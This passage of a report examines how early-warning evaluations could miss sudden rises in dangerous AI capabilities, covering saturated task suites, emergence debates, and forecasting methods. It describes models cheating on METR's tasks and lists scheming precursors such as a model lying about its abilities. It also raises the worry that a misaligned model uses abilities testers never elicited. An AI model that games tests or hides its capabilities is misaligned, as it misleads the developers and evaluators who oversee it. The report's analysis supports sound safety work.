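| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting every cheat as a failure makes the model look too weak if it could have solved the task honestly but took an easier route. Counting every cheat as a success includes the false positives that Bova and colleagues excluded. Excluding the cheating attempts removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most near the ceiling. A developer with an alert threshold of 40 hours could have concluded from the same test runs that the model was below the threshold or clearly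 above it, depending on how it counted the cheating.

Adding tasks would not be enough to show whether a model that cheated has the skill, since it might cheat on those too. Testers can fix the flaws that allowed the cheating and rerun the tasks, or read the transcripts and judge whether the model had the skill anyway. Google DeepMind's experts made such a judgement about two of the hacking exercises that Gemini 3 Pro solved. Finding an unintended way to the answer may itself be evidence of the skill being tested if the test is of hacking, but it may be evidence of something else if the test is of machine-learning research.

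METR still had to assess GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, and did not believe that it could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This is a sensible fallback, but a trend is least useful for spotting a model that departs from it, and part of the other evidence came from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

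### Raising the ceiling

Adding harder tasks fixes a saturated suite. METR did this in November 2026, more than six months after its notice about the 16-hour limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a news report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

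Tasks of this length are slow to build. To measure how long one takes, an evaluator has to pay a skilled person for a week, or several people if it wants a reliable average. If they all fail, it has to estimate the length instead. In March, METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which is a wide margin for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold.

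Open-ended tasks can test abilities that automatic scoring misses. Newsroom America reports that one of METR's new tasks had models design AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. This suggests that success on tasks with checkable answers can overstate how well a model would do research on its own. But people have to grade open-ended work, so each round takes longer and its result depends partly on who grades.

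## Whether capabilities can jump between two tests

Harder tasks and better elicitation help a developer measure the model it has today. To get early warning, the developer also has to allow for the capability the model will gain before the next round of testing, which is *g* in the buffer condition. The examples so far depend on the developer being able to estimate this gain in advance. If capabilities can rise suddenly, even excellent tests could fail to give warning.

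Whether a rise in capabilities exceeds the safety buffer between two tests, and so counts as a capability jump, depends on the testing schedule as well as the model. Suppose effective compute grows steadily by a factor of eight over six months, and the buffer is 6x. With monthly tests, effective compute grows about 1.4x between rounds, so the alert comes while most of the buffer remains. With tests every six months, a model just below the alert threshold at one round is past the critical threshold by the next.

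More frequent testing fixes this case because the growth is fast but steady. It wouldn't help if the model gained all 8x at once, for example because someone connected it to better software. A developer can prepare for a sudden jump only by keeping a wider buffer or by knowing that it is coming.

### What can cause a jump

A skill can appear suddenly as models get bigger. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

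A new training method can also cause a jump, as it did in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

Sometimes a model's score jumps because people find a better way to use it, even though the model itself hasn't changed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of finding and exploiting security flaws in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. After a project called Naptime gave it new scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several.

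A developer gets more notice of some of these causes than others. It plans large training runs months ahead and knows when it is trying a new training method, so it can schedule extra tests for both. It may get no notice of better scaffolding for a released model, because anyone can invent it. In the buffer condition, such scaffolding shows that the original test under-elicited the model, since GPT-4 Turbo could have exploited those bugs on the day of that test.

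### The precursor argument

The case for early warning evaluations rests on three premises:

1. Dangerous abilities have weaker precursors, which a model has to acquire first.
2. The tests cover those precursors and would reveal them.
3. The precursors appear at least one test interval before the dangerous ability, plus the time that safeguards need.

If all three assumptions hold and a model shows no precursors, its developer can safely keep training it until the next round of tests. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody can currently justify these assumptions.

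The case for precursors is strongest when a harm consists of known steps. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines precursors as "but for" skills, without which a model can't perform a certain action. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) gives examples of precursors to scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. One is the ability to lie about what it can do.

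Barnett and Thiergart object that capabilities don't necessarily arrive in a predictable order. A third factor could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time. For example, a model that became much better at planning might learn to carry out both single stages of an attack and whole attacks in the same training run.

A model can't complete an attack more often than it completes the hardest step, so it can't have the dangerous ability without the skills that the attack requires. But it could acquire all of those skills at once, between two tests. The skills are also necessary only for the attacks that testers have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. Such a model might not need the skills on a human expert's list.

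Even if the precursors exist, tests with narrow tasks or weak elicitation can miss them. Precursors within one field can also progress separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them advance at different rates, so a test of one could falsely reassure evaluators about the other. Barnett and Thiergart add that models can pick up skills from material they encounter during a task. A model that narrowly failed every component test might look safe, then learn the missing skills during an attack.

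A developer can reduce this problem by scoring leniently, as with Anthropic's rule of one success in ten tries, and by testing versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept that enough effort of this kind could, in principle, make tests useful for judging how people might misuse an existing model. They think current tests fall well short of that, and that a misaligned model might use abilities no tester had brought out.

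The hardest premise to defend is that a precursor ability will appear early enough for a test to catch it before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could fail. The gap between the two abilities could be smaller than expected, so that a model gains both between two rounds of testing. Or there could be no gap, because a breakthrough in training, or just in elicitation, raises both abilities at once.

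More frequent tests can work when the gap is small, but not when there is no gap. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that tests before release could still prevent misuse by the public if nobody steals the weights, but these tests would come too late if a misaligned model did severe harm during training or internal use.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and to halt development if they can't. How reasonable this is depends partly on how often dangerous abilities would arrive without warning. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether models gain abilities suddenly at all.

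### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance is no better than chance up to a certain model size, then rises well above it. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Berti and colleagues counted 137 of them in the paper's appendix.

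The amount of training compute at which an ability appeared also differed between model families. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 family rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² training operations, and Google's LaMDA family at about 10²³, five times as many. If a developer had used one family to set a 6x buffer for the other, this difference could have used up nearly all of the buffer.

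The Word in Context test gave another misleading flat result. In this test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did clearly better than chance with about eight times the training compute and no major change in architecture.

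Wei and colleagues already saw that scoring could partly explain sudden jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, gradual improvement can look like a sudden breakthrough. On six of the tasks, small models got better at predicting the correct answer while their scores stayed near chance. But this improvement didn't let the researchers predict when the scores would rise, and some of the sudden rises occurred on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer entirely right.

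*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparent jumps in capability mainly to how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has *L* parts and the model gets each part right independently with probability *p*. The chance of a perfect answer is then *p*^*L*. Under the same assumptions, the chance of completing a ten-step task is *p*^10.

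| Success per step | Average number of steps passed, if tested separately | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

As the success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, the average number of steps passed rises by less than a fifth, while the chance of completing the task rises more than fivefold. At the bottom of the scale, by contrast, the model improves greatly, from five steps to eight, but still almost always fails the complete task.

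Testing with only a few attempts makes the rise look even sharper. A model with 60% success per step completes the task 0.6% of the time, so if testers run it 20 times, it has an 89% chance of failing every time. If it did, they would record a score of zero and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many parts of each answer were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden rises became smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

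Berti and colleagues think this goes too far. The smoother score counts wrong symbols, so answering 2724 instead of 9724 counts as only one small error, even though the answer is off by 7,000. They also object to the cutoff Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence across BIG-Bench, which required the total rise in score to be 100 times the typical rise between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would reach only 8.5 times, though most people would call the last step a jump.

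Schaeffer and colleagues found a smooth measure after the skill had appeared, when they already knew what to look at. For early warning, a developer has to choose a measure before the dangerous ability appears, and then work out what level of that measure corresponds to danger.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Later work found sudden changes that remain when a different score is used. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training and compared their results on two multiple-choice exams with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. Performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. The same turning point appeared when the researchers scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually.

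A small change in training data can have a similar effect. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gu and others, who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. The models began to learn the facts in the biographies only when these made up more than a critical share of the mixture. Below that share, they memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. If models learn specialised biological knowledge in the same way, a developer could cause a jump by adding a modest amount of scientific text, without using more compute.

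*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggests why both sides of the dispute can find evidence for their view. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models of each size on addition, then tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into one group that had learned to add the longer numbers and another that had not.

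As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result changed suddenly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model per size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a jump, depending on luck. The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

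They saw a similar split in 80 copies of a small language model after partly resetting and retraining each one. On a multiple-choice exam, some copies scored close to zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Much of the difference came from whether a copy had learned to answer in the right format, so the experiment is weak evidence about dangerous skills. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

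A frontier developer usually trains only one model at each size, so it can't see how often training at that size would produce a given skill. Suppose the chance that a training run produces a dangerous skill is 20% for one generation, 40% for the next and 60% for the one after. The developer might see two models without the skill, then one that has it. Better tests of the first two wouldn't have helped, because those models lacked the skill. Training much smaller models several times at each size might show the probability rising, if models that small ever develop the skill.

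Evidence from larger samples suggests gradual change. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) examined twelve benchmarks using public results from two sets of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. None showed the classic sudden rise. But averages over thousands of models can hide jumps in individual ones, just as the average in Zhao and colleagues' experiment rose more smoothly than the most common result. An early warning evaluation tests one model, so the smooth average is only partly reassuring.

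*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that how performance is scored explains some reported jumps but not all. It also describes attempts to find changes inside a model that come before changes in its behaviour. A reliable internal sign could give warning while the model still fails every task, but researchers don't yet know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's workings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that even developers often struggle to predict how models acquire new capabilities.

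### When the harm is all-or-nothing

Partial credit is better for tracking progress, but real harm may depend on completing the whole task. A thief who gets past nine of ten security barriers hasn't stolen anything, and a laboratory protocol with one serious mistake may produce no virus. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing a ten-step attack rises from 11% to 60%. The jump in the whole-task score then reflects a jump in danger, even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

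An alert threshold based on single steps can still give warning in this case, but the last few percentage points per step matter most.

The success rate per step also depends on how people use the model. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time. If it can detect a failure and make one more independent attempt at that step, its success rate per step rises to 96%, and its chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. A modest change in scaffolding can therefore have a larger effect than a new generation of models.

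Some harms don't require a model to complete the whole task. An attacker can sell data from a half-finished intrusion, and an expert can take over at the step where the model gets stuck. In these cases, a threshold based on whether the model can complete an attack alone may be too high. The model could become dangerous when used by a skilled attacker while its score on complete attacks is still close to zero.

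### Reasoning models in 2024

Reasoning models are the clearest recent example of a new training method producing a jump in general capability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, which allows comparisons between models over longer periods than any one benchmark does. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 130.0. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 142.7.

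The best score thus rose 12.7 points in six months. According to Epoch AI, it has since risen by about 14 points a year, which would be about 7 points in six months. The best model without reasoning training had reached only 135.2 by December, so ordinary progress accounts for about 5 points of the rise and reasoning models for the other 7.5.

The index follows the best model from any company, but a safety buffer has to cover a single developer's gains. OpenAI's own gain was slightly larger. Its August version of GPT-4o scored 129.1, its first reasoning models scored about 136 in September, and o1 scored nearly 14 points above the August model in December. That gain took a little over four months and equals almost a year's progress at the later rate.

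A developer that tested every six months could have seen this as one large rise, while quarterly tests would probably have split it into two. OpenAI also had access to its models before release and knew it was using a new method. An early trial on a smaller model could have given some warning, though not necessarily of how well the method would work at full scale.

Reasoning training also sped up later progress. Epoch puts the rate at 6 points a year for models without it, less than half the rate for reasoning models. A developer that kept its old test interval would have faced more than twice the previous gain between tests, even after the initial jump.

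This was a real jump in general capability, and better reasoning very likely helped with hacking or biology too. But the index doesn't measure how close a model is to causing severe harm. Nobody can convert 12.7 index points into a share of a safety buffer, so the index alone can't show whether any model made a dangerous jump.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose far more abruptly in 2026. The benchmark is a set of interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but the best AI score around the benchmark's release in March was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 3 September).

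Between Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and Claude Opus 5, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from nearly zero to almost a third. Epoch AI's index suggests that steady progress could account for much of this rise. The two models score 155.0 and 161.6 on the index, and the difference of 6.6 points is almost exactly what its trend of 14 points a year would predict.

A benchmark score can jump when all the benchmark's tasks become solvable at about the same level of ability. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark in its index, and where the curve is steep, a small gain in general capability produces a much higher score. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

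The models may also have become much better at exploring unfamiliar environments, which would help an attacker inside an unfamiliar network. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether this skill transfers to a real network, so the jump in scores doesn't show a jump in dangerous capability.

### The break in AISI's cyber trend

AISI tests models on hacking tasks, so its results are much more direct evidence of the danger. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded both" trends.

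A developer using the November estimate would have expected task length to grow about 1.7x in six months, and one using the February estimate about 2.4x. Both would have planned for too little growth. AISI didn't know whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

The size of the break is also uncertain because both models were close to the ceiling of the suite, which had only six tasks of eight hours or longer. AISI found a much smaller change in METR's software results, where including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. Hacking may have advanced faster than other software skills, or the small number of long tasks may have exaggerated the difference.

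The simulated networks provide stronger evidence of a dangerous skill. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in three of ten. These results show that the model could connect many separate skills into a complete attack, but not that it could break into a well-protected company, because both exercises start with the attacker already inside a small network that nobody is defending.

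An earlier checkpoint of the same model had completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the newer one would still do this much better by chance almost one time in five. The first success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, and AISI concluded that notable jumps don't always require a new model release. A developer that tested only the first version of each model would miss such jumps.

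AISI's case gives the best evidence of the three for a sudden rise in dangerous capability, but it doesn't establish that a model crossed both of a developer's thresholds between two rounds of testing. That would require knowing where the developer had set the thresholds and when it had last tested.

The all-or-nothing effect is especially strong in an exercise this long. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with 90% success per step would complete the attack about 3% of the time. At 98%, it would do so about half the time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a series of rising thresholds for cyber skills, starting when a model's rate of completing the whole exercise is distinguishable from zero. But a model with 90% success per step would have about a 70% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, so testers could easily miss the first threshold until shortly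 before the model became reliable. AISI also records the average number of steps each model completes, and an alert threshold based on that number could be triggered earlier.

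## Predicting the next test result from earlier ones

A developer can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, but it can try to predict the model's score. In the buffer condition, the forecast supplies *g*, the gain before the next round of tests, plus a margin for forecast error. Suppose a developer without a forecast has to allow for an 8x gain in effective compute between two rounds. If it can reliably predict a gain of 3x, give or take a factor of 1.5, it only has to allow for 4.5x. The developer can also bring July's tests forward to April if the trend suggests that a model will reach the alert threshold in May.

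### Skills that no model shows yet

The hardest skill to forecast is one that every existing model lacks, because scores that are all zero show no trend to extend. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to create a trend by fine-tuning models on the task. Scores then start to rise at an earlier stage of pre-training, and using more fine-tuning examples makes them rise even earlier.

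Snell and colleagues took copies saved during the training of a model with 3 billion parameters, which did little or no better than chance on four benchmarks. They fine-tuned the copies on different amounts of data and, for each amount *D*, estimated the pre-training loss *E* at which scores began to rise. To these results they fitted the curve

*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*

where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants. Following the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should acquire the skill without fine-tuning. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters then showed where the skill really appeared.

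All four predictions fell within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point. Snell and colleagues left out the most advanced copies to test how far ahead the method works. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they could still predict the skill from models with 4.3 times less training compute. The figure was 3.9 times for school mathematics, 2.3 times for a grammar test and only 1.9 times for common-sense questions. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase in training compute could therefore have predicted two of the four skills about one round ahead, but would have missed the other two.

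An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in model size. In another trial, with Meta's Llama 2 models on hard programming problems, Snell and colleagues predicted that the skill would appear 0.15 nats beyond the largest model. That meant going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the prediction, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model of that size.

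These results date from 2024 and come from models that were small even then. The method also needs training examples, often at least a few hundred, so a developer with thirteen simulated attacks doesn't have enough. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills.

### From general ability to one hard score

Once some models score a little above zero, results from other companies' models become useful. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes standard benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families. Three combinations of these scores explained about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a rough measure of general ability, explained nearly 80%. Within a family, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute,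 but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve from these combined scores to the score on a harder task. On such a curve, each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If the factor is three, a success rate of 2% rises to 6%, 16%, 36% and then 62%. The later rises look like a jump, but someone who had measured the first two points accurately could have predicted them.

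Ruan and colleagues normally fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and checked it on 30 stronger ones. It predicted several skills that other researchers had called emergent, much more accurately than training compute alone did. In a separate test on agent tasks, it predicted GPT-4's performance from that of weaker models. They published their forecasts in May 2024 and compared them four months later with the results of 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1. The forecasts held up, which is better evidence for the method than a fit to old data.

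The low end of the curve is hard to measure for dangerous capabilities. On a suite of thirteen tasks tried once each, a model with a 6% success rate fails all of them almost half the time. Developers also rarely publish results for dozens of models on the same dangerous task, so there may be too few data points to fit the curve.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends the approach by placing models on a common scale of ability. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Over six months, that is a gain of 0.23 to 0.34 units. This range is precise enough to plan with if the trend continues and the developer knows how many units separate its model from a dangerous level of ability.

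### Success rates too low to observe

A developer can also find a trend in a series of failed tests by breaking the task into parts. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided each task into milestones, started the model from a prepared state at each one, and combined the success rates.

On a task with four milestones, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phuong and colleagues put the upper bound on the chance of completing the whole task at less than 1 in 2,700. Forty failed runs of the complete task would have lowered the upper bound only to about 9%. Milestone testing doesn't predict a later model's score by itself, but a developer can extend the trend in milestone success rates across successive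 models.

Milestone estimates tend to understate a model's success rate, which is more dangerous than overstating it. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with the results of running ten tasks from start to finish 100 times each. When a run counted as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the estimates were good, and only one of the ten true success rates fell outside the 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven fell outside it, because models had found ways to reach the answer without passing every milestone, as an attacker would.

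Phuong and colleagues had a second method for tasks on which models failed even single milestones. At each step, an expert picks the most useful of several suggestions from the model, and the estimate falls as the expert gives more help. If the expert takes the model's *i*-th most likely suggestion, the method gives that step a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), so even the top suggestion gets only one half. A model whose first suggestion was right ten times in a row would get an estimate of about 0.1% for a task that it could do alone. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low and barely correlated with the true success rates.

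Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues add that a model's chance of completing a task over repeated attempts depends on how much progress it loses after each failure. This matters more for real attacks, where the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a task has four milestones and a model has a 1% chance of passing each one per attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the start, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts at single milestones is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, the chance is almost 2%. For the record of forty failures from 2024, they calculated how many attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They found it could make at least 169 if failures erase all progress, and 10 if they erase none. The lower number is often the relevant one, because an intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next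 step fails.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A released model may answer billions of requests, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of that number. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small-scale tests to predict harmful answers at the larger scale. For each of 100 to 1,000 test queries, they measure the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer, even when *p* is far below 1%. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the larger number of queries expected after release.

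−ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 8 for the worst query in 100 and 4 for the worst in 1,000. If the pattern holds, it should be 2 for the worst in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.03%, 2%, 14% and 37%. Testers who saw only refusals in the first hundred queries would therefore have reason to expect that the worst query in 100,000 often works.

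Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts of the worst query across up to 90,000 queries, and of the chance of at least one harmful answer across up to 500,000. Most of the tests used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by far more. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

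*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same branch of statistics to 7,725 harmful queries. Estimates from 30% of the queries closely matched the risk in the other 70%, but this extrapolates to a set only a little more than twice as large.

Both sets of forecasts are for a fixed model that receives more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when attackers adapt their queries to the model, and their method can't predict what the next model will be able to do. The method helps a developer after release, when the weights stay the same and the number of users grows.

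### METR's time horizon as a trend

The best-known forecast of future models extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. They estimated that the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024.

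If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times, each for a trend with a different starting point. Newsroom America's report on the November update gives a doubling time of four months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 1.4x | 1.9x | 3.6x |
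| 131 days (models since 2023) | 1.6x | 2.6x | 6.9x |
| 4 months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 8x |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 2.0x | 4.2x | 17x |

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On METR's older suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would mean a 3.2x increase in six months instead of 4.2x. New tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which made the line between them steeper.

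These differences affect a developer's estimate of when its model will cross a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a horizon of 40 hours and the model's horizon is now 12 hours. The horizon has to double 1.7 times, which takes five months at the fastest rate in the table and eleven at the slowest. If the 12-hour figure could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the estimate widens to between two and 18 months. A developer that tests every three months therefore can't rule out a crossing before its next round of tests.

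Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's January figures, models took about two years to go from 3.5 minutes to an hour, then about nine months to go from an hour to more than five. On Fithian's estimates of difficulty, the later step was probably bigger, so progress may have sped up more than the doubling times suggest.

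### Why task length need not track danger

METR's suite consists mainly of software and research tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues present its latest results as evidence about AI research. Hacking uses many of the same skills, yet AISI's hacking trend moved differently from METR's software trend this year. Biology has less in common with software, and task length is a poor guide to how much a model could help a biologist or chemist. A model could complete a week-long programming task and still not know why a cell culture keeps dying, or it could supply in two minutes the one fact that a competent chemist lacked.

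The 50% success rate also doesn't match the success rates that matter for risk. An attacker who can try a hundred times for little money may need only a 2% success rate, while someone handling a pathogen may need to be right nearly every time. Two models with the same horizon at 50% can have different horizons at these other rates.

Measured horizons also come from tasks with clear goals and scores. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI at work. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that the models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, and staff may give better models messier work. The objection to extrapolating from clearly scored tasks is strongest for AI research, which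 requires a lot of judgement, and weaker for hacking, because an attacker's program can check by itself whether it has gained access.

### How forecasts have fared

The seven-month trend from March 2025 was soon too slow. It predicts that the best model's horizon would grow from about an hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, to a little over three hours a year later. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Even if the true figure was half of that, the forecast was too low by a factor of almost two. The 89-day trend would have predicted roughly 15 hours, which is higher than METR's estimate.

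The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and from people with a strong forecasting record, found in 2026 that the median expert, too, was underestimating progress on benchmarks.

Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and reported in November that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use but called that share very uncertain. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

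A doubled pace makes a large difference to a testing schedule. If effective compute had been growing 35x a year, twice the pace would be about 1,200x a year, and a 4x gain would take ten weeks instead of nearly five months. The comparison is rough because METR measured progress on an index of benchmarks with checkable answers, which may exaggerate real improvement. Outsiders also can't judge the estimate well because, Infobae reports, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors.

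Part of the surprise came from using only public models. An earlier estimate of 1.7x, in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, rose to 1.9x when METR included models that the company had not released. Forecasts based on released models lack the most recent several months of data.

The public record has other gaps. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones and turned into an audit of the data. Few records contained both a model's capability and the resources behind it, and new versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the old scale. Many results also came from a handful of sources, so two forecasts that agree may rest on the same measurements.

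### Forecasts in the EU Code

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers define tiers of systemic risk, at least some of them in terms of capabilities, and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. Developers have to give their reasons, including their assumptions and the uncertainty in their estimate.

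An estimate of this kind is close to a forecast of lead time, so a developer can compare it with the time it needs to build safeguards. If the safeguards need five months and the estimated range starts at three, the developer is already late. But each company defines its own tiers, and a very wide range of dates is hard to prove wrong. The estimates would be more useful if the AI Office kept them and compared them with what happened, since a company that is always surprised by its own models needs a wider buffer.

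### When the training method changes

All of these forecasts assume that future models will resemble past ones in some respect. Snell and colleagues used models that differed only in size and amount of training data, and they warn that the results may not carry over to models trained in another way. Ruan and colleagues could predict the gain from letting a model reason step by step, but only because they could already measure that technique on weaker models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, every model that set a new record after October 2024 is a reasoning model, so anyone who fitted a trend before then had no data on the method behind those records.

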